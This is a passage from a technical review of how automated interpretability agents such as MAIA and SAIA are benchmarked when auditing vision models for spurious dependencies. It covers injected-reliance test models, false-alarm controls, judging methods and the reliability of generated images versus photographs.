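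Li and colleagues also found that when the attribute is missing, accuracy drops by less than five percentage points for $\alpha$ up to 0.3 and collapses above 0.5. A cut-off would explain this pattern. If a model detects a vase whenever the score exceeds 0.5, a vase that originally scored 0.8 is still detected at $\alpha = 0.3$, where its score is 0.56, but missed at $\alpha = 0.5$, where its score is 0.40.

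### The 130 test models

Grounding DINO serves as the object detector in all the test models. The attribute detector is usually SigLIP, a model like CLIP that compares an image with a phrase such as "a red bus". For age and gender it is FairFace, which classifies faces. The models fall into four groups:

| Group | Attributes | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Five colours, two materials | 31 | A red bus, a ceramic vase |
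| Context | Six settings, various states | 40 | A bird on a beach, an open umbrella |
| Demographic | Gender and age, usual association | 30 | An apron on a woman, glasses on an older person |
| Counterfactual | Gender and age, reversed | 30 | An apron on a man, glasses on a younger person |

The lists in the appendix add up to 131 models, one more than Li and colleagues state. The 18 categories are five colours, two materials, six settings, two genders and two age groups, plus one category for an object's state, such as a kite being flown or a bicycle being ridden.

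The design makes it hard to do well by guessing. Each of five objects (bus, umbrella, tie, kite and frisbee) appears in all five colours, so an agent that always answered "red" would be correct on five of the 25 colour models. Every object in the demographic group also appears in the counterfactual group with the opposite preference, so an agent that reported the stereotype without running any experiments would be correct on half of the 60 models in these two groups.

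Li and colleagues included counterfactual reliances, which run against the usual association, to test whether SAIA can find dependencies that its backbone would not predict. The benchmark treats men in dresses, men with cats and men with books all as reversed associations, but of these, only photographs of men in dresses are rare. The average over the group may therefore understate how hard the unusual cases are.

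Another ten models combine two attributes. Five give a high score only if both are present (for example, a bus that is red and in a city), and the other five if either is present (a bench that is wooden or on a beach).

### How true is the ground truth?

A composed model does whatever its detectors do, which may differ from its written description. Suppose the attribute detector correctly reports the attribute in a share $h$ of the images that have it, and wrongly reports it in a share $w$ of those that don't. If the object detector gives every picture the score $s$, the average reliance is

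$$s\,[1-\alpha(1-h)] - s\,[1-\alpha(1-w)] = \alpha\,s\,(h-w)$$

With $s = 0.8$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $h = 0.95$ and $w = 0.15$, the reliance is 0.32 instead of 0.40. Random mistakes of this kind weaken the dependency and make it harder to find, but don't change its direction.

Systematic mistakes are worse. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that hair length affected the errors of two gender classifiers. If FairFace also tended to misclassify long-haired men as women, an apron detector built to score aprons higher when worn by women would also score them higher when worn by long-haired men. An agent that reported "long hair" would be right about the test model, but a judge who compared its answer with "worn by women" might mark it wrong. Similarly, SigLIP might match a blue bus in front of a red wall to "a red bus".

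Grounding DINO is a trained network, so it can have unintended dependencies of its own. If it gave higher scores to large ties in the centre of a picture, every tie model in the benchmark would too. The written answer would not include this dependency, so an agent that found it would get no credit.

Schwettmann and colleagues measured how often Vicuna was right, but Li and colleagues did not measure how often their attribute detectors are right about the test images. They ran the correct descriptions through the same predictiveness test as the agent's answers. This partly checks the detectors, since a correct description would predict the scores badly if its detector often failed. But a high score on the test would not rule out additional dependencies.

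A composed model also behaves more simply than a trained network. When the attribute is missing, the model's score falls by the same fraction in every picture. In a trained network, the effect may be large in kitchens and small in museums, and it may depend on several attributes. An agent that does well on composed models may therefore do worse on trained networks. Failure on composed models is more reliable evidence, because an agent that cannot find a single strong dependency with a fixed effect is unlikely to find a subtle one.

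For 15% of the numeric functions in FIND, Schwettmann and colleagues trained a small neural network to approximate the function, and the agent examined that network. Researchers could likewise train an image classifier to reproduce the scores of a composed model, then use paired edits to measure how much of the reliance it had learned. The agent would then audit a real trained network whose strongest dependency the researchers had chosen.

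### Clean models and false alarms

SAIA's benchmark has no clean models (models without an injected reliance), so it cannot measure how often an agent reports a dependency that doesn't exist, which an auditor also needs to know. Suppose an agent finds 90% of serious dependencies but also reports one for 30% of the target concepts that have none. It would score 90% on a benchmark without clean models. But if 20 of 100 target concepts have a serious dependency, the agent would make 18 correct reports and 24 false ones, so more than half of its reports would be wrong.

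Li and colleagues could create a control with little extra work by setting $\alpha$ to zero, which would remove the attribute's added effect. Grounding DINO would still have its own dependencies, so someone would have to check each reported dependency with paired edits before calling the report false. In FIND, 15% of the basic numeric functions return noise on part of their range, and the agent has to say where this happens, if anywhere. The other 85% can be used to test whether the agent reports noisy regions that don't exist.

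Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) tested a fixed pipeline for audio classifiers in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. For each of five target sounds, they trained one network on clips in which the target always came with a companion sound, such as applause with laughter, and a second, clean network on clips without the companion. To check whether the first network had learned the shortcut, they compared its average recall on test clips with and without the companion.

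| Target and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without | Pipeline's word for the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous sound" |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |

The first four differences are statistically significant, so those networks had learned the shortcut, and the pipeline clearly identified it in three cases. The dog network had not learned to use the clock, and the pipeline did not report one. Without the recall comparison, this correct omission would have counted as a miss. The pipeline also reported no companion sound for any of the five clean networks.

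Bolaños and colleagues count all five clean networks as successes, but their standard is lenient because the pipeline passes if the target sound is among the concepts it reports, even if it also reports others. For the clean applause network, it also reported "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise". The researchers attribute "explosion" to a mistake in describing the applause. Crowd noise was common in the clips and may be a real dependency that nobody planted. A stricter standard might count some of these concepts as false alarms. Five networks are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a method that raised a false alarm for 45% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in five.

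A benchmark should also contain things that the model is meant to use. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) reports a test on 400 synthetic driving scenes in which the researchers knew whether each object should matter to the driving program. About 265 of the 1,790 test cases involved an object that should not matter. A simple method that flagged objects with a strong influence on the program found most of these, but only 34% of its flags were correct. Many of the incorrect flags were on objects that a driver should react to, such as a car cutting into the lane. An agent auditing a vision model can make the same mistake if it reports every attribute that changes the score.

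## How often do agents recover a known dependency?

Most published tests of MAIA and SAIA measure how well a description predicts a model's scores, or which of two descriptions is closer to the truth, rather than counting correct answers. Li and colleagues counted full recoveries only for ten models with two dependencies each, and SAIA found both in five of them. In the other tests, both agents usually do better than methods that run no experiments, but SAIA's lead is modest on the most trustworthy measure.

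### MAIA on synthetic neurons

Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA with MILAN and with human experts on their 85 synthetic neurons. MILAN, a model from 2022, describes what a neuron's exemplars have in common without running experiments. The experts used MAIA's tools to run their own experiments on a quarter of the neurons.

In each forced-choice comparison, ten paid online judges saw the true description and two candidates, and each picked the candidate closer to the true description. Random picks would score 0.5 on average. For a neuron that responds to tails, the candidates might be "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals".

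| Comparison | Share of trials won by the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 0.73 |
| MAIA against experts | 0.53 |
| Experts against MILAN | 0.83 |

MAIA clearly beat MILAN, but its lead over the experts is too small to be meaningful. The paper gives error margins of 0.001 or less, which cannot be right for samples of this size. With ten judges for each of about 21 neurons, the margin on 0.53 is at least 0.07. The margin on 0.73 is at least 0.03, and more if judges of the same neuron tend to agree.

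A description can also win this test and still be wrong. For example, "animals" would probably beat "circular objects" as a description of the tail neuron.

In another test, on trained networks, the experts did better than MAIA. People read a description of a neuron and tried to pick which of four sets of photographs activated it most. They were right 65 to 79% of the time with MAIA's descriptions, 70 to 85% with the experts' and 48 to 66% with MILAN's, where guessing would give 25%. The gap between MAIA and the experts was largest, at 14 percentage points, for DINO, a vision transformer. MAIA may therefore match experts only on simple concepts like those of the synthetic neurons.

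Rott Shaham and colleagues also tested which of MAIA's tools matter, using 25 neurons from each of three trained networks. MAIA's descriptions were most accurate on average when it could use both real exemplars and generated images.

Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, a better image generator, also raised the average activity on pictures that fitted the description from 3.56 to 4.64 for ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 for CLIP. For DINO, the average fell from 1.98 to 1.88. Part of the gain may come from the test itself, since Rott Shaham and colleagues also used DALL-E 3 to make the test pictures.

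### Sorting the neurons of a dog classifier

Rott Shaham and colleagues also tested MAIA on a network trained on data with a planted correlation. The data came from Spawrious, a dataset of generated pictures of four dog breeds. Each breed usually appears on one particular background in the training images, but the pairings change in the test images. A network that has learned to identify breeds by their backgrounds will therefore make many errors on the test images.

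The researchers trained a small network, ResNet-18, on Spawrious and used a statistical method to pick the 50 most informative of the 512 neurons in its final layer. MAIA then ran experiments on each of the 50 and labelled it "selective" if it responded to a single breed whatever the background, and "spurious" otherwise. MAIA kept 22 neurons, and the researchers trained a simple classifier on them using images that still had the original pairings of breed and background.

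The table compares this classifier with others. "Balanced" means that the researchers used images in which breed and background were unrelated.

| How the neurons were chosen | Neurons | Data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons (original network) | 512 | Original | 0.731 |
| Statistical method | 50 | Original | 0.779 |
| At random from the 50 | 22 | Original | 0.705 |
| Statistical method | 22 | Original | 0.757 |
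| Captions from MILAN | 23 | Original | 0.786 |
| Captions from GPT-4V | 23 | Original | 0.690 |
| MAIA's experiments | 22 | Original | 0.837 |
| Statistical method | 22 | Balanced | 0.865 |

MAIA's judgements account for just over half of the rise in accuracy from 0.731 to 0.837. The statistical method had already reached 0.779 with 50 neurons, and MAIA's choice of 22 among those 50 added the remaining 0.058. Using fewer neurons does not explain MAIA's gain, because a random choice of 22 lowered accuracy.

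The statistical method did only slightly better with balanced data, at 0.865. That classifier also learned its weights from balanced images, so even a perfect choice of neurons might not have closed the gap.

The result for GPT-4V is the best evidence that the experiments mattered. GPT-4V is also MAIA's backbone, but here it only captioned each neuron's exemplars, and the researchers kept the neurons whose captions mentioned dogs and not backgrounds. Accuracy was 0.690, slightly worse than a random choice. Exemplars alone are misleading in this dataset. If most of the corgis stand in a jungle, a neuron that responds to jungle will have exemplars full of corgis. MAIA could generate a corgi on a beach and see whether the neuron still responded. (The comparison is not perfect, because people applied the rule for choosing neurons from captions, while MAIA made its own decisions.)

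The final accuracy reflects MAIA's 50 judgements as a group, so it does not show how many were correct. For example, a few background neurons among the 22 might lower accuracy only slightly if the classifier gave them small weights.

MAIA's instructions also helped it considerably. They listed the four breeds and the five environments in the training images, but not which breeds appeared in which environments, and told it to answer "spurious" when in doubt. It could settle most cases by testing 20 combinations of breed and background. An agent auditing an unfamiliar model has no such list. The experiment shows that MAIA can test for a kind of dependency it has been told to suspect, but gives much less evidence about whether it would have thought of backgrounds by itself.

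MAIA generated its test images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the dataset's images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4. So the test images probably resembled the training images more closely than they would in an audit of a model trained on photographs.

### SAIA on models with one dependency

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on their 130 composed models at two reliance strengths, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.9$. A missing attribute cuts the score by 50% at the lower strength and by 90% at the higher one, as their poster confirms.

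They compared SAIA with three baselines:

- a MILAN-style method, which describes the reliance from exemplars alone
- a MAIA-style agent, which has SAIA's tools and backbone but stops at its first conclusion
- an ensemble of ten MAIA-style agents working separately, from which the researchers take the description with the highest predictiveness score.

They also scored the correct descriptions, which gives a ceiling for the predictiveness score.

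SAIA's average predictiveness score rose over the rounds at both strengths and ended well above all three baselines, close to the ceiling. The score levelled off early at $\alpha = 0.9$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it started lower, fluctuated in the early rounds and needed more rounds to level off.

The ceiling is lower at $\alpha = 0.5$ because even a correct description predicts the scores less well when the effect is weaker. Suppose the object detector gives 0.9 to a clearly visible vase and 0.4 to a half-hidden one, and the test model relies on flowers. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the clear vase without flowers scores 0.45 and the half-hidden vase with flowers scores 0.40, so no cut-off can put both on the correct side. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the clear vase without flowers scores only 0.09, so a cut-off can separate the two.

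Li and colleagues also ran a forced-choice test with GPT-4 as the judge. At $\alpha = 0.9$, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description in 59 to 62% of trials, depending on the baseline. A 60% rate could mean that SAIA's description was better for 60% of the models and worse for 40%, or that it was better for 20% and equally good for the rest, with GPT-4 choosing at random when the two were equal.

These figures are not comparable with MAIA's 0.73 against MILAN, which came from human judges and different test models.

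GPT-4 judged each pair ten times, and the paper reports margins of error of 0.02 to 0.03. But repeating a judgement gives less information than testing another model. If GPT-4 gave the same answer all ten times, the effective sample would be 130 models and the margin would be about 0.08, so a preference of 0.59 would be barely distinguishable from chance.

### Why the forced-choice test carries more weight

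The predictiveness score is nearly the same test as SAIA's self-evaluation, except that it counts correct predictions instead of comparing averages. SAIA revises its description until it passes the self-evaluation, and Li and colleagues then grade that description on predictiveness. The MILAN-style method and the single MAIA-style agent don't revise their descriptions against a similar test.

The final grade uses new pictures, so a description that passed self-evaluation by luck probably won't pass again. New pictures help less with confounding, because new classroom pictures for the teddy bear detector would contain children too. Li and colleagues used a different image generator for the final test, but any good generator would put children in a classroom.

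In the forced-choice test, GPT-4 compares each description with the dependency that the researchers injected, which is not shown to SAIA. A description that predicts well for the wrong reason should lose to one that names the right attribute. The test is therefore the more independent evidence, although it depends on how reliably GPT-4 picks the closer wording.

The comparison with the ensemble of ten agents partly answers the objection. The ensemble also uses the predictiveness score to choose its answer, and it gets ten attempts, while SAIA usually stops after two to four rounds. SAIA still scored higher, so its lead cannot come only from keeping the best of several tries.

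SAIA beat the ensemble, even though the ensemble's score may have been inflated. If Li and colleagues reported the same score they had used to pick the best description, that score was too high. For example, if ten descriptions each predict 70% of pictures correctly in the long run, the best of the ten will get about 85% right on a set of 20 pictures, on average, just by luck.

But the ensemble can only choose among descriptions that its agents wrote without seeing any test pictures. SAIA's agent sees the pictures, prompts and scores from each failed self-evaluation and writes its next description to fit them. This may lead it to the true cause or only to a description that suits this type of test, and comparing it with the ensemble does not show which. A fairer control would be an agent that receives the same number of new pictures and scores between rounds, but from prompts unrelated to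 its last description.

The forced-choice results are also a reason to be cautious about the predictiveness score. GPT-4 preferred SAIA over all three baselines by almost the same margin, so the baselines were probably about equally close to the truth. The ensemble picked the most predictive of ten descriptions, but this seems to have brought it little closer to the truth than a single agent's conclusion, or even a description of the exemplars. If higher predictiveness reliably meant a more accurate description, SAIA's margin over the ensemble should have been clearly smaller.

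### Models with two dependencies

Li and colleagues built ten models with two dependencies each. They used five pairs of attributes, such as a bus's red colour and a city setting, and built one model of each type per pair. The table shows how many of the attributes each agent found.

| Model type | Agent | Both | One | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes required | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
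| Both attributes required | MAIA-style | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Either attribute is enough | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Either attribute is enough | MAIA-style | 0 | 2 | 3 |

When the model requires both attributes, an incomplete answer tends to fail self-evaluation, as in the earlier bench example, and the scores help the agent identify the missing attribute. The MAIA-style agent had no such check and usually stopped at one attribute.

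Dependencies are harder to find when either attribute is enough on its own, because each can hide the other's effect. The table below gives the scores for buses that the object detector rates at 0.8, with $\alpha = 0.9$.

| Bus | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Red, in a city | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Red, in the countryside | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Blue, in a city | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Blue, in the countryside | 0.08 | 0.08 |

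Suppose the agent starts with a red bus in a city and changes one attribute at a time. If the model requires both the colour and the setting, each edit lowers the score to 0.08, and the agent finds both dependencies. If either is enough, neither edit changes the score, and the agent may conclude that colour and setting don't matter. In that second case, if the agent starts with a blue bus in a city instead, moving the bus to the countryside reveals the reliance on cities. But painting the bus red leaves the score at 0.80, so colour still seems irrelevant.

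An agent that has found one of the two attributes has little reason to continue, because an answer that names only that one can pass self-evaluation. The two sample answers in SAIA's instructions also name only one attribute each.

MAIA's original instructions made stopping even more likely, because they told the agent to revise its hypotheses only when new pictures scored higher than earlier ones. A second sufficient attribute only equals the best score so far, so it would not prompt a revision. Rott Shaham and colleagues also saw MAIA stop too soon on ordinary neurons. In one run, a single generated underwater picture activated a neuron more strongly than the exemplars had, and MAIA gave an overly specific description without testing anything else.

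Li and colleagues think early stopping probably explains the poor results on these models. It can account for the one model where SAIA found only one of the two attributes, but SAIA found neither in three of the five. In those three, SAIA had trouble isolating the attributes at all and sometimes named something that accompanies them, such as the "traditional park benches".

With only five models of each type, the difference between the types could be chance. Finding both attributes in four of five models is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 28 to 99%, and finding them in one of five is compatible with a rate from 1 to 72%. SAIA's lead over the MAIA-style agent is less likely to be chance. SAIA fully recovered the attributes in five of ten models and the MAIA-style agent in none, and a gap that large would occur about 3% of the time if the two were equally good.

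Li and colleagues suggest a branching search that makes the agent look for further dependencies after finding one. For the bus detector, an agent that had found the reliance on cities would next test only buses outside cities, where painting a blue bus red would raise the score from 0.08 to 0.80.

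## What do audits report about real models, and can generated images be trusted?

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models in which nobody had planted a dependency: CLIP and a version of YOLOv8 trained for driving. They had no known answer to compare the findings with, so they checked them on photographs. All five attributes that SAIA reported were associated with higher scores in the photographs too, but the score differences were often much larger or smaller than in the generated images.

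### What the agents found

SAIA reported that CLIP scores teachers higher in classrooms and scientists higher in traditional laboratories. YOLOv8 scored bikers higher when they were shown from behind or at 45 degrees, and pedestrians higher near crosswalks. SAIA also reported a dependency in CLIP's scores for wine glasses. Li and colleagues believe nobody had documented these dependencies before.

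MAIA's findings on the classifier ResNet-152 are less certain. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, MAIA looked for Labrador retrievers that the classifier was likely to mislabel and reported black ones, which suggests that the classifier favours yellow fur. The work was exploratory, and Rott Shaham and colleagues did not measure the effect on photographs. An auditor could easily run a first check by sorting the 50 Labrador photographs in ImageNet's validation set by colour and comparing error rates. Colour is partly legitimate evidence, though, because ImageNet has a separate class for flat-coated retrievers, which are usually black. Even a careful classifier would confuse some black Labradors with them.

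MAIA's failure to find a preference in the flagpole class may be due to its image generator. Rott Shaham and colleagues give "a flagpole without a flag" as an example of a prompt the generator handles unreliably. If MAIA used such prompts to test whether flags raise the score, the images meant to lack flags may have contained them, which could have hidden the effect. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence from MAIA does not prove that a model has no bias.

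### The check on photographs

For each of SAIA's five findings, Li and colleagues selected photographs with and without the reported attribute and averaged the model's scores:

| Model and concept | Generated, with | Generated, without | Gap | Photographs, with | Photographs, without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
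| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.42 |

Li and colleagues take the agreement in direction as strong support for using generated images. All five directions would agree by chance only about 3% of the time, so the agreement is probably not luck. But the sizes of the gaps agree poorly. All three CLIP gaps shrank, and the one for wine glasses almost vanished, though rounding in the averages means the unrounded gap could be anywhere from 0 to 0.02. Both YOLOv8 gaps grew, and the one for bikers became five times as large. Li and colleagues don't report the number of photographs or a margin of error for the averages, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

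A generated picture can score higher or lower than a comparable photograph without spoiling an audit. If the shift is the same with and without the attribute, it cancels out when the auditor subtracts one average from the other. If the shifts are $b_1$ with the attribute and $b_0$ without it, then

$$\text{gap}_{\text{generated}} = \text{gap}_{\text{photographs}} + (b_1 - b_0)$$

For pedestrians, $b_1$ is 0.54 − 0.49 = 0.05 and $b_0$ is 0.33 − 0.07 = 0.26. Generated pictures therefore raised the score much more when there was no crosswalk, which halved the gap.

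The photographs may also be misleading, because this comparison is observational. People on crosswalks may be closer to the camera than people elsewhere, and detectors more easily find people who appear larger. The invented scores below show how much this could affect the comparison.

| | Near a crosswalk | Elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the camera | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Far away | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

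If 80% of the pedestrians near crosswalks were close to the camera, but only 10% of the other pedestrians were, the averages would be 0.49 and 0.07, the same as in the real check. In that case, the crosswalk itself would add less than 0.10. Comparing pedestrians of similar size, or editing the crosswalks out of the photographs, would show how much of the difference comes from the crosswalk.

Generated pictures may also contain too few small figures. In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) compared generated and real drone images of five kinds of scene. In three of them, about 1% or fewer of the generated objects were small enough to fall within the size range of the smallest quarter of real objects. If Li and colleagues' generator also drew mostly large, clear pedestrians, YOLOv8 would find many of them with or without a crosswalk, which would fit its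 higher averages on generated pictures.

The CLIP gaps may have shrunk because generated scenes are too typical. A generator given the word "classroom" may always draw a blackboard and rows of desks, whereas real classrooms vary more. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) offers indirect evidence. It tests classifiers trained on pictures from various generators, including Flux-dev, the generator in SAIA's self-evaluation. The classifier trained on Flux-dev pictures was 95.5% accurate on new Flux-dev pictures and 19.3% accurate on photographs. The paper concludes that classes are easier to tell apart in generated pictures. CLIP learned from web images, so this experiment does not measure CLIP's behaviour, but pictures that exaggerate the differences between classes may also exaggerate the differences between settings.

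### From a score to a decision

A program that searches a picture archive can rank images by their CLIP scores for a single phrase, such as "A picture of a teacher". If pictures of teachers in classrooms score higher, they move up the list. How far they move depends on how close together the other scores are. If most pictures of teachers score within 0.02 of one another, a gap of 0.02 would change the order considerably.

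Classification depends on several phrases. The usual method multiplies each similarity $s$ by about 100 and turns the results into probabilities:

$$P(\text{teacher}) = \frac{e^{100\,s_{\text{teacher}}}}{\sum_k e^{100\,s_k}}$$

The sum covers all available classes. The invented example below has only two, and its scores for "teacher" match the averages on photographs.

| | Classroom | Elsewhere |
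|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "teacher" | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Similarity to "student" | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Probability of "teacher" | 27% | 88% |

The classroom raises the score for "teacher" but raises the score for "student" even more, so the classifier is less likely to answer "teacher". If the score for "student" had been 0.24 in both places, the probability of "teacher" would have risen from 27% elsewhere to 73% in the classroom. A gap of 0.02 can therefore reverse a decision in either direction or make no difference, depending on the other phrases. SAIA measured only the score for the target concept, so its finding about teachers does not show how a classifier built on CLIP would label them. An auditor of such a classifier should give the agent the final probability as its score.

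YOLOv8's scores are easier to interpret, because a user typically keeps every detection above a fixed cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.25. The photographs without a crosswalk had an average score that rounds to 0.07, and scores cannot be negative, so at most 30% of these photographs could have exceeded the cut-off. By the same reasoning, the detector found the biker in at most 14% of the photographs from the less favoured angles. Near crosswalks, it must have found the pedestrian in at least 31% of the photographs, and probably many more. The detector therefore missed most of the pedestrians away from crosswalks in this sample, but the cause could be the missing crosswalks or something else, such as distance.

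### How image tools mislead an audit

Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA's image editor sometimes failed to remove an object, removed the wrong one, or changed too much or too little of the picture. It also had trouble with instructions that referred to the position of other objects, and with unusual requests such as replacing a person with a vase. MAIA's image generator sometimes added things, left things out, or gave an attribute to the wrong object. For example, a prompt for a red bus beside a white house might produce a white bus beside a red house. These errors sometimes led MAIA to a wrong conclusion.

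Different failures distort the result in different directions. Suppose the true reliance is $R$, a share $q$ of the edits change nothing, and a share $r$ destroy the target concept, which lowers the score by $d$. If the other edits work, the measured reliance is

$$R_{\text{measured}} = (1 - q - r)\,R + r\,d$$

With $R = 0.10$, $q = 0.2$, $r = 0.1$ and $d = 0.8$, the result is 0.15, which is 50% higher than the true value. If the model did not rely on the attribute, the same faulty edits would still produce a measured reliance of 0.08. An auditor who saw only the averages could easily report this as a finding.

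Default associations, such as the generator's tendency to draw a man for "a person wearing a tie", are harder to notice because each picture matches its prompt. An agent would have to look at the whole set to notice that it contained no women.

The biker finding depends heavily on whether the generator follows instructions about the camera angle. If it often ignored them, both groups of generated pictures would contain a mixture of views, which might explain why their averages differed by only 0.03. In *Lacking Data?* (2025), researchers tried to generate aerial pictures of muskoxen on snow. DALL-E 3 produced a larger share of usable pictures than DALL-E 2. But the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced so few usable pictures that the researchers stopped after 200, and its errors included the wrong viewing angle.

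Careful selection can remove many bad pictures. In *CoLT-Drive* (2026), five people rated photographs alongside edited driving scenes that had passed the researchers' checks, without knowing which pictures were real. The edited scenes averaged 4.31 out of 5 for realism and 4.47 for physical plausibility, while the photographs averaged 4.58 and 4.63. Newer tools can therefore make convincing pictures, but a realistic picture may still show the wrong thing, and people cannot tell by looking whether a classifier would score it the same as a photograph.

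An auditor can easily measure some of an editor's side effects by running photographs through it without requesting a change and comparing the audited model's scores before and after. *PRISM* (2025) used this control on medical images and found that a classifier's outputs barely changed, although the reconstruction garbled small text. The control would detect an editor that blurs every image, but not one that changes a person's hair whenever it changes their sex.

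### Two stress tests

Li and colleagues deliberately broke SAIA's image generator in two ways. In the first test, they replaced half of the agent's prompts with blank text, so the generator returned unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials, while testing hypotheses or during self-reflection. It then ignored the bad pictures or changed its approach, often by editing an exemplar photograph instead of generating a new picture.

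SAIA missed one in five unrelated pictures. That is not very reassuring, because an unrelated picture probably doesn't contain the target concept and so is about the easiest failure to spot. If a "trial" means a single prompt, half of all the pictures were good and SAIA accepted another 10% that were bad, so one in six of the pictures it used was irrelevant. It would probably miss subtler errors more often, such as a bus of the right colour in the wrong setting.

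In the second test, Li and colleagues used the tie detector that relies on men and replaced "a person" in the agent's prompts to set the share of men at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. SAIA found the reliance at all five levels, though more slowly when most of the pictures showed men. The chance that four pictures of "a person wearing a tie" would all show men, leaving no women for comparison, is 32% at the 75% level and 0.4% at the 25% level.

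SAIA could succeed even at 100% because the researchers changed only the phrase "a person", so the agent could still write "a woman wearing a tie" and get an image of a woman. A harder test would use a generator that draws men even when prompted for women. The test also covered only one detector and one well-known association, and the agent's instructions list gender as a possible source of bias. An agent might be slower to notice that its generator always draws wine glasses half full or bicycles facing left.

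Self-reflection helps when the generator's errors vary randomly from one picture to the next. It helps less if the generator makes the same mistake every time, because the pictures for the final check will contain it too. A second generator for that check would reveal mistakes that the two do not share, and photographs would be better still.

### Do scores on generated images predict scores on photographs?

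The recent evidence mostly concerns models' accuracy rather than which attributes they rely on. Zhi and colleagues studied whether a generated test set would lead someone to choose the same model as a set of photographs. In one test, four models looked for debris on roads in 76 real and 200 generated drone images. All four did worse on the generated images, but their ranking stayed the same, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was clearly the best on both sets. One model, Rex-Omni, made about five times as many false detections per generated image as per real image (10.2 versus 1.9), although it found about as many pieces of actual debris. A generated test set can therefore lead someone to the right model but misrepresent the kinds of mistakes that model makes.

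In another case, different models scored best on the real photographs and the generated images. The test ran four vehicle and pedestrian detectors on 1,610 drone photographs and 446 generated images. The table gives their average precision, a measure of detection accuracy with a maximum of 100.

| Detector | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.5 | 26.4 |
| RF-DETR | 19.1 | 39.1 |
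| YOLO11m | 19.0 | 31.4 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.3 | 31.2 |

Faster R-CNN ranked first on the photographs but last on the generated images. Generation may not have caused the change, because the two sets also showed different kinds of scene. The detectors also scored so close together on the photographs that their order there may be partly chance. But RF-DETR scored 20 points higher on the generated images than on the photographs, while Faster R-CNN scored only 6 points higher, so an auditor could not correct for the shift by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

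Other studies also find that the scores shift, but not always in the same direction. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) reports that models agreed less with people's descriptions of synthetic street scenes than of photographs, although the models ranked the same on 50 images of each kind. *What's in Common?* (2025) also found synthetic images harder for most models, and suggests that unusual scenes, such as one with a rubber duck as big as a remote control, may be the reason.

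*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) studied models trained only on synthetic images. Models that made more errors on synthetic test images also tended to make more errors on real ones. But the researchers were able to build networks that did well on synthetic images and badly on real ones, and no test using only synthetic images could have detected the problem. They built these networks deliberately, so ordinary models may rarely behave this way.

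The evidence is better for simple changes to image quality. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared models' performance on artificially degraded images with their performance on real driving scenes in bad conditions. The two correlated at 0.78 to 0.86 on one measure of accuracy and 0.69 to 0.77 on another. A program can apply such changes to a photograph with a fixed formula, without redrawing the scene. An agent that suspects a classifier relies on blur or brightness could test it this way and avoid most of the problems with generated images.

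None of these studies measured whether an attribute's effect carries over from generated images to photographs. The table from Li and colleagues makes this comparison directly, but for only five attributes. Together, the evidence supports using generated images to find candidates and perhaps to predict the direction of an effect, but it gives little reason to trust the size. An auditor who ranked YOLOv8's problems by the generated images would have given the biker finding low priority, because a gap of 0.03 seems negligible for a detector.

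### Which findings matter?

Score gaps alone do not show whether a dependency is harmful. A carmaker would need to know how often its pedestrian detector misses people away from crosswalks at distances where the car still has time to stop. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres per second, so detecting someone one second late could be fatal. A miss in a single video frame may not matter if the detector finds the person in the next frame. The car may also have other sensors that could detect the person.

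If a publisher used CLIP to choose illustrations of scientists, its bias toward laboratories would make geologists in the field and mathematicians at blackboards appear less often. For wine glasses, a gap of 0.01 on photographs may be too small to affect a search or do much harm.

Whether a dependency counts as a shortcut also depends on what the model has to tell apart. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* audits a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. The method edits one learned feature of an image at a time and keeps only edits that change the intended feature and reverse the classifier's answer. The audit found that the classifier relied on railway tracks. Tracks are good evidence that a picture shows a train, but both kinds of car run on them, so the researchers treated the dependency as a shortcut. The edited pictures also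 showed that the label "tracks" was too broad, because the feature responded to a central view down a receding track, not to rails in general. After the researchers retrained the classifier to ignore this view, its average accuracy across combinations of car type and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%.

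## Does the agent learn from its experiments or report what it expected to find?

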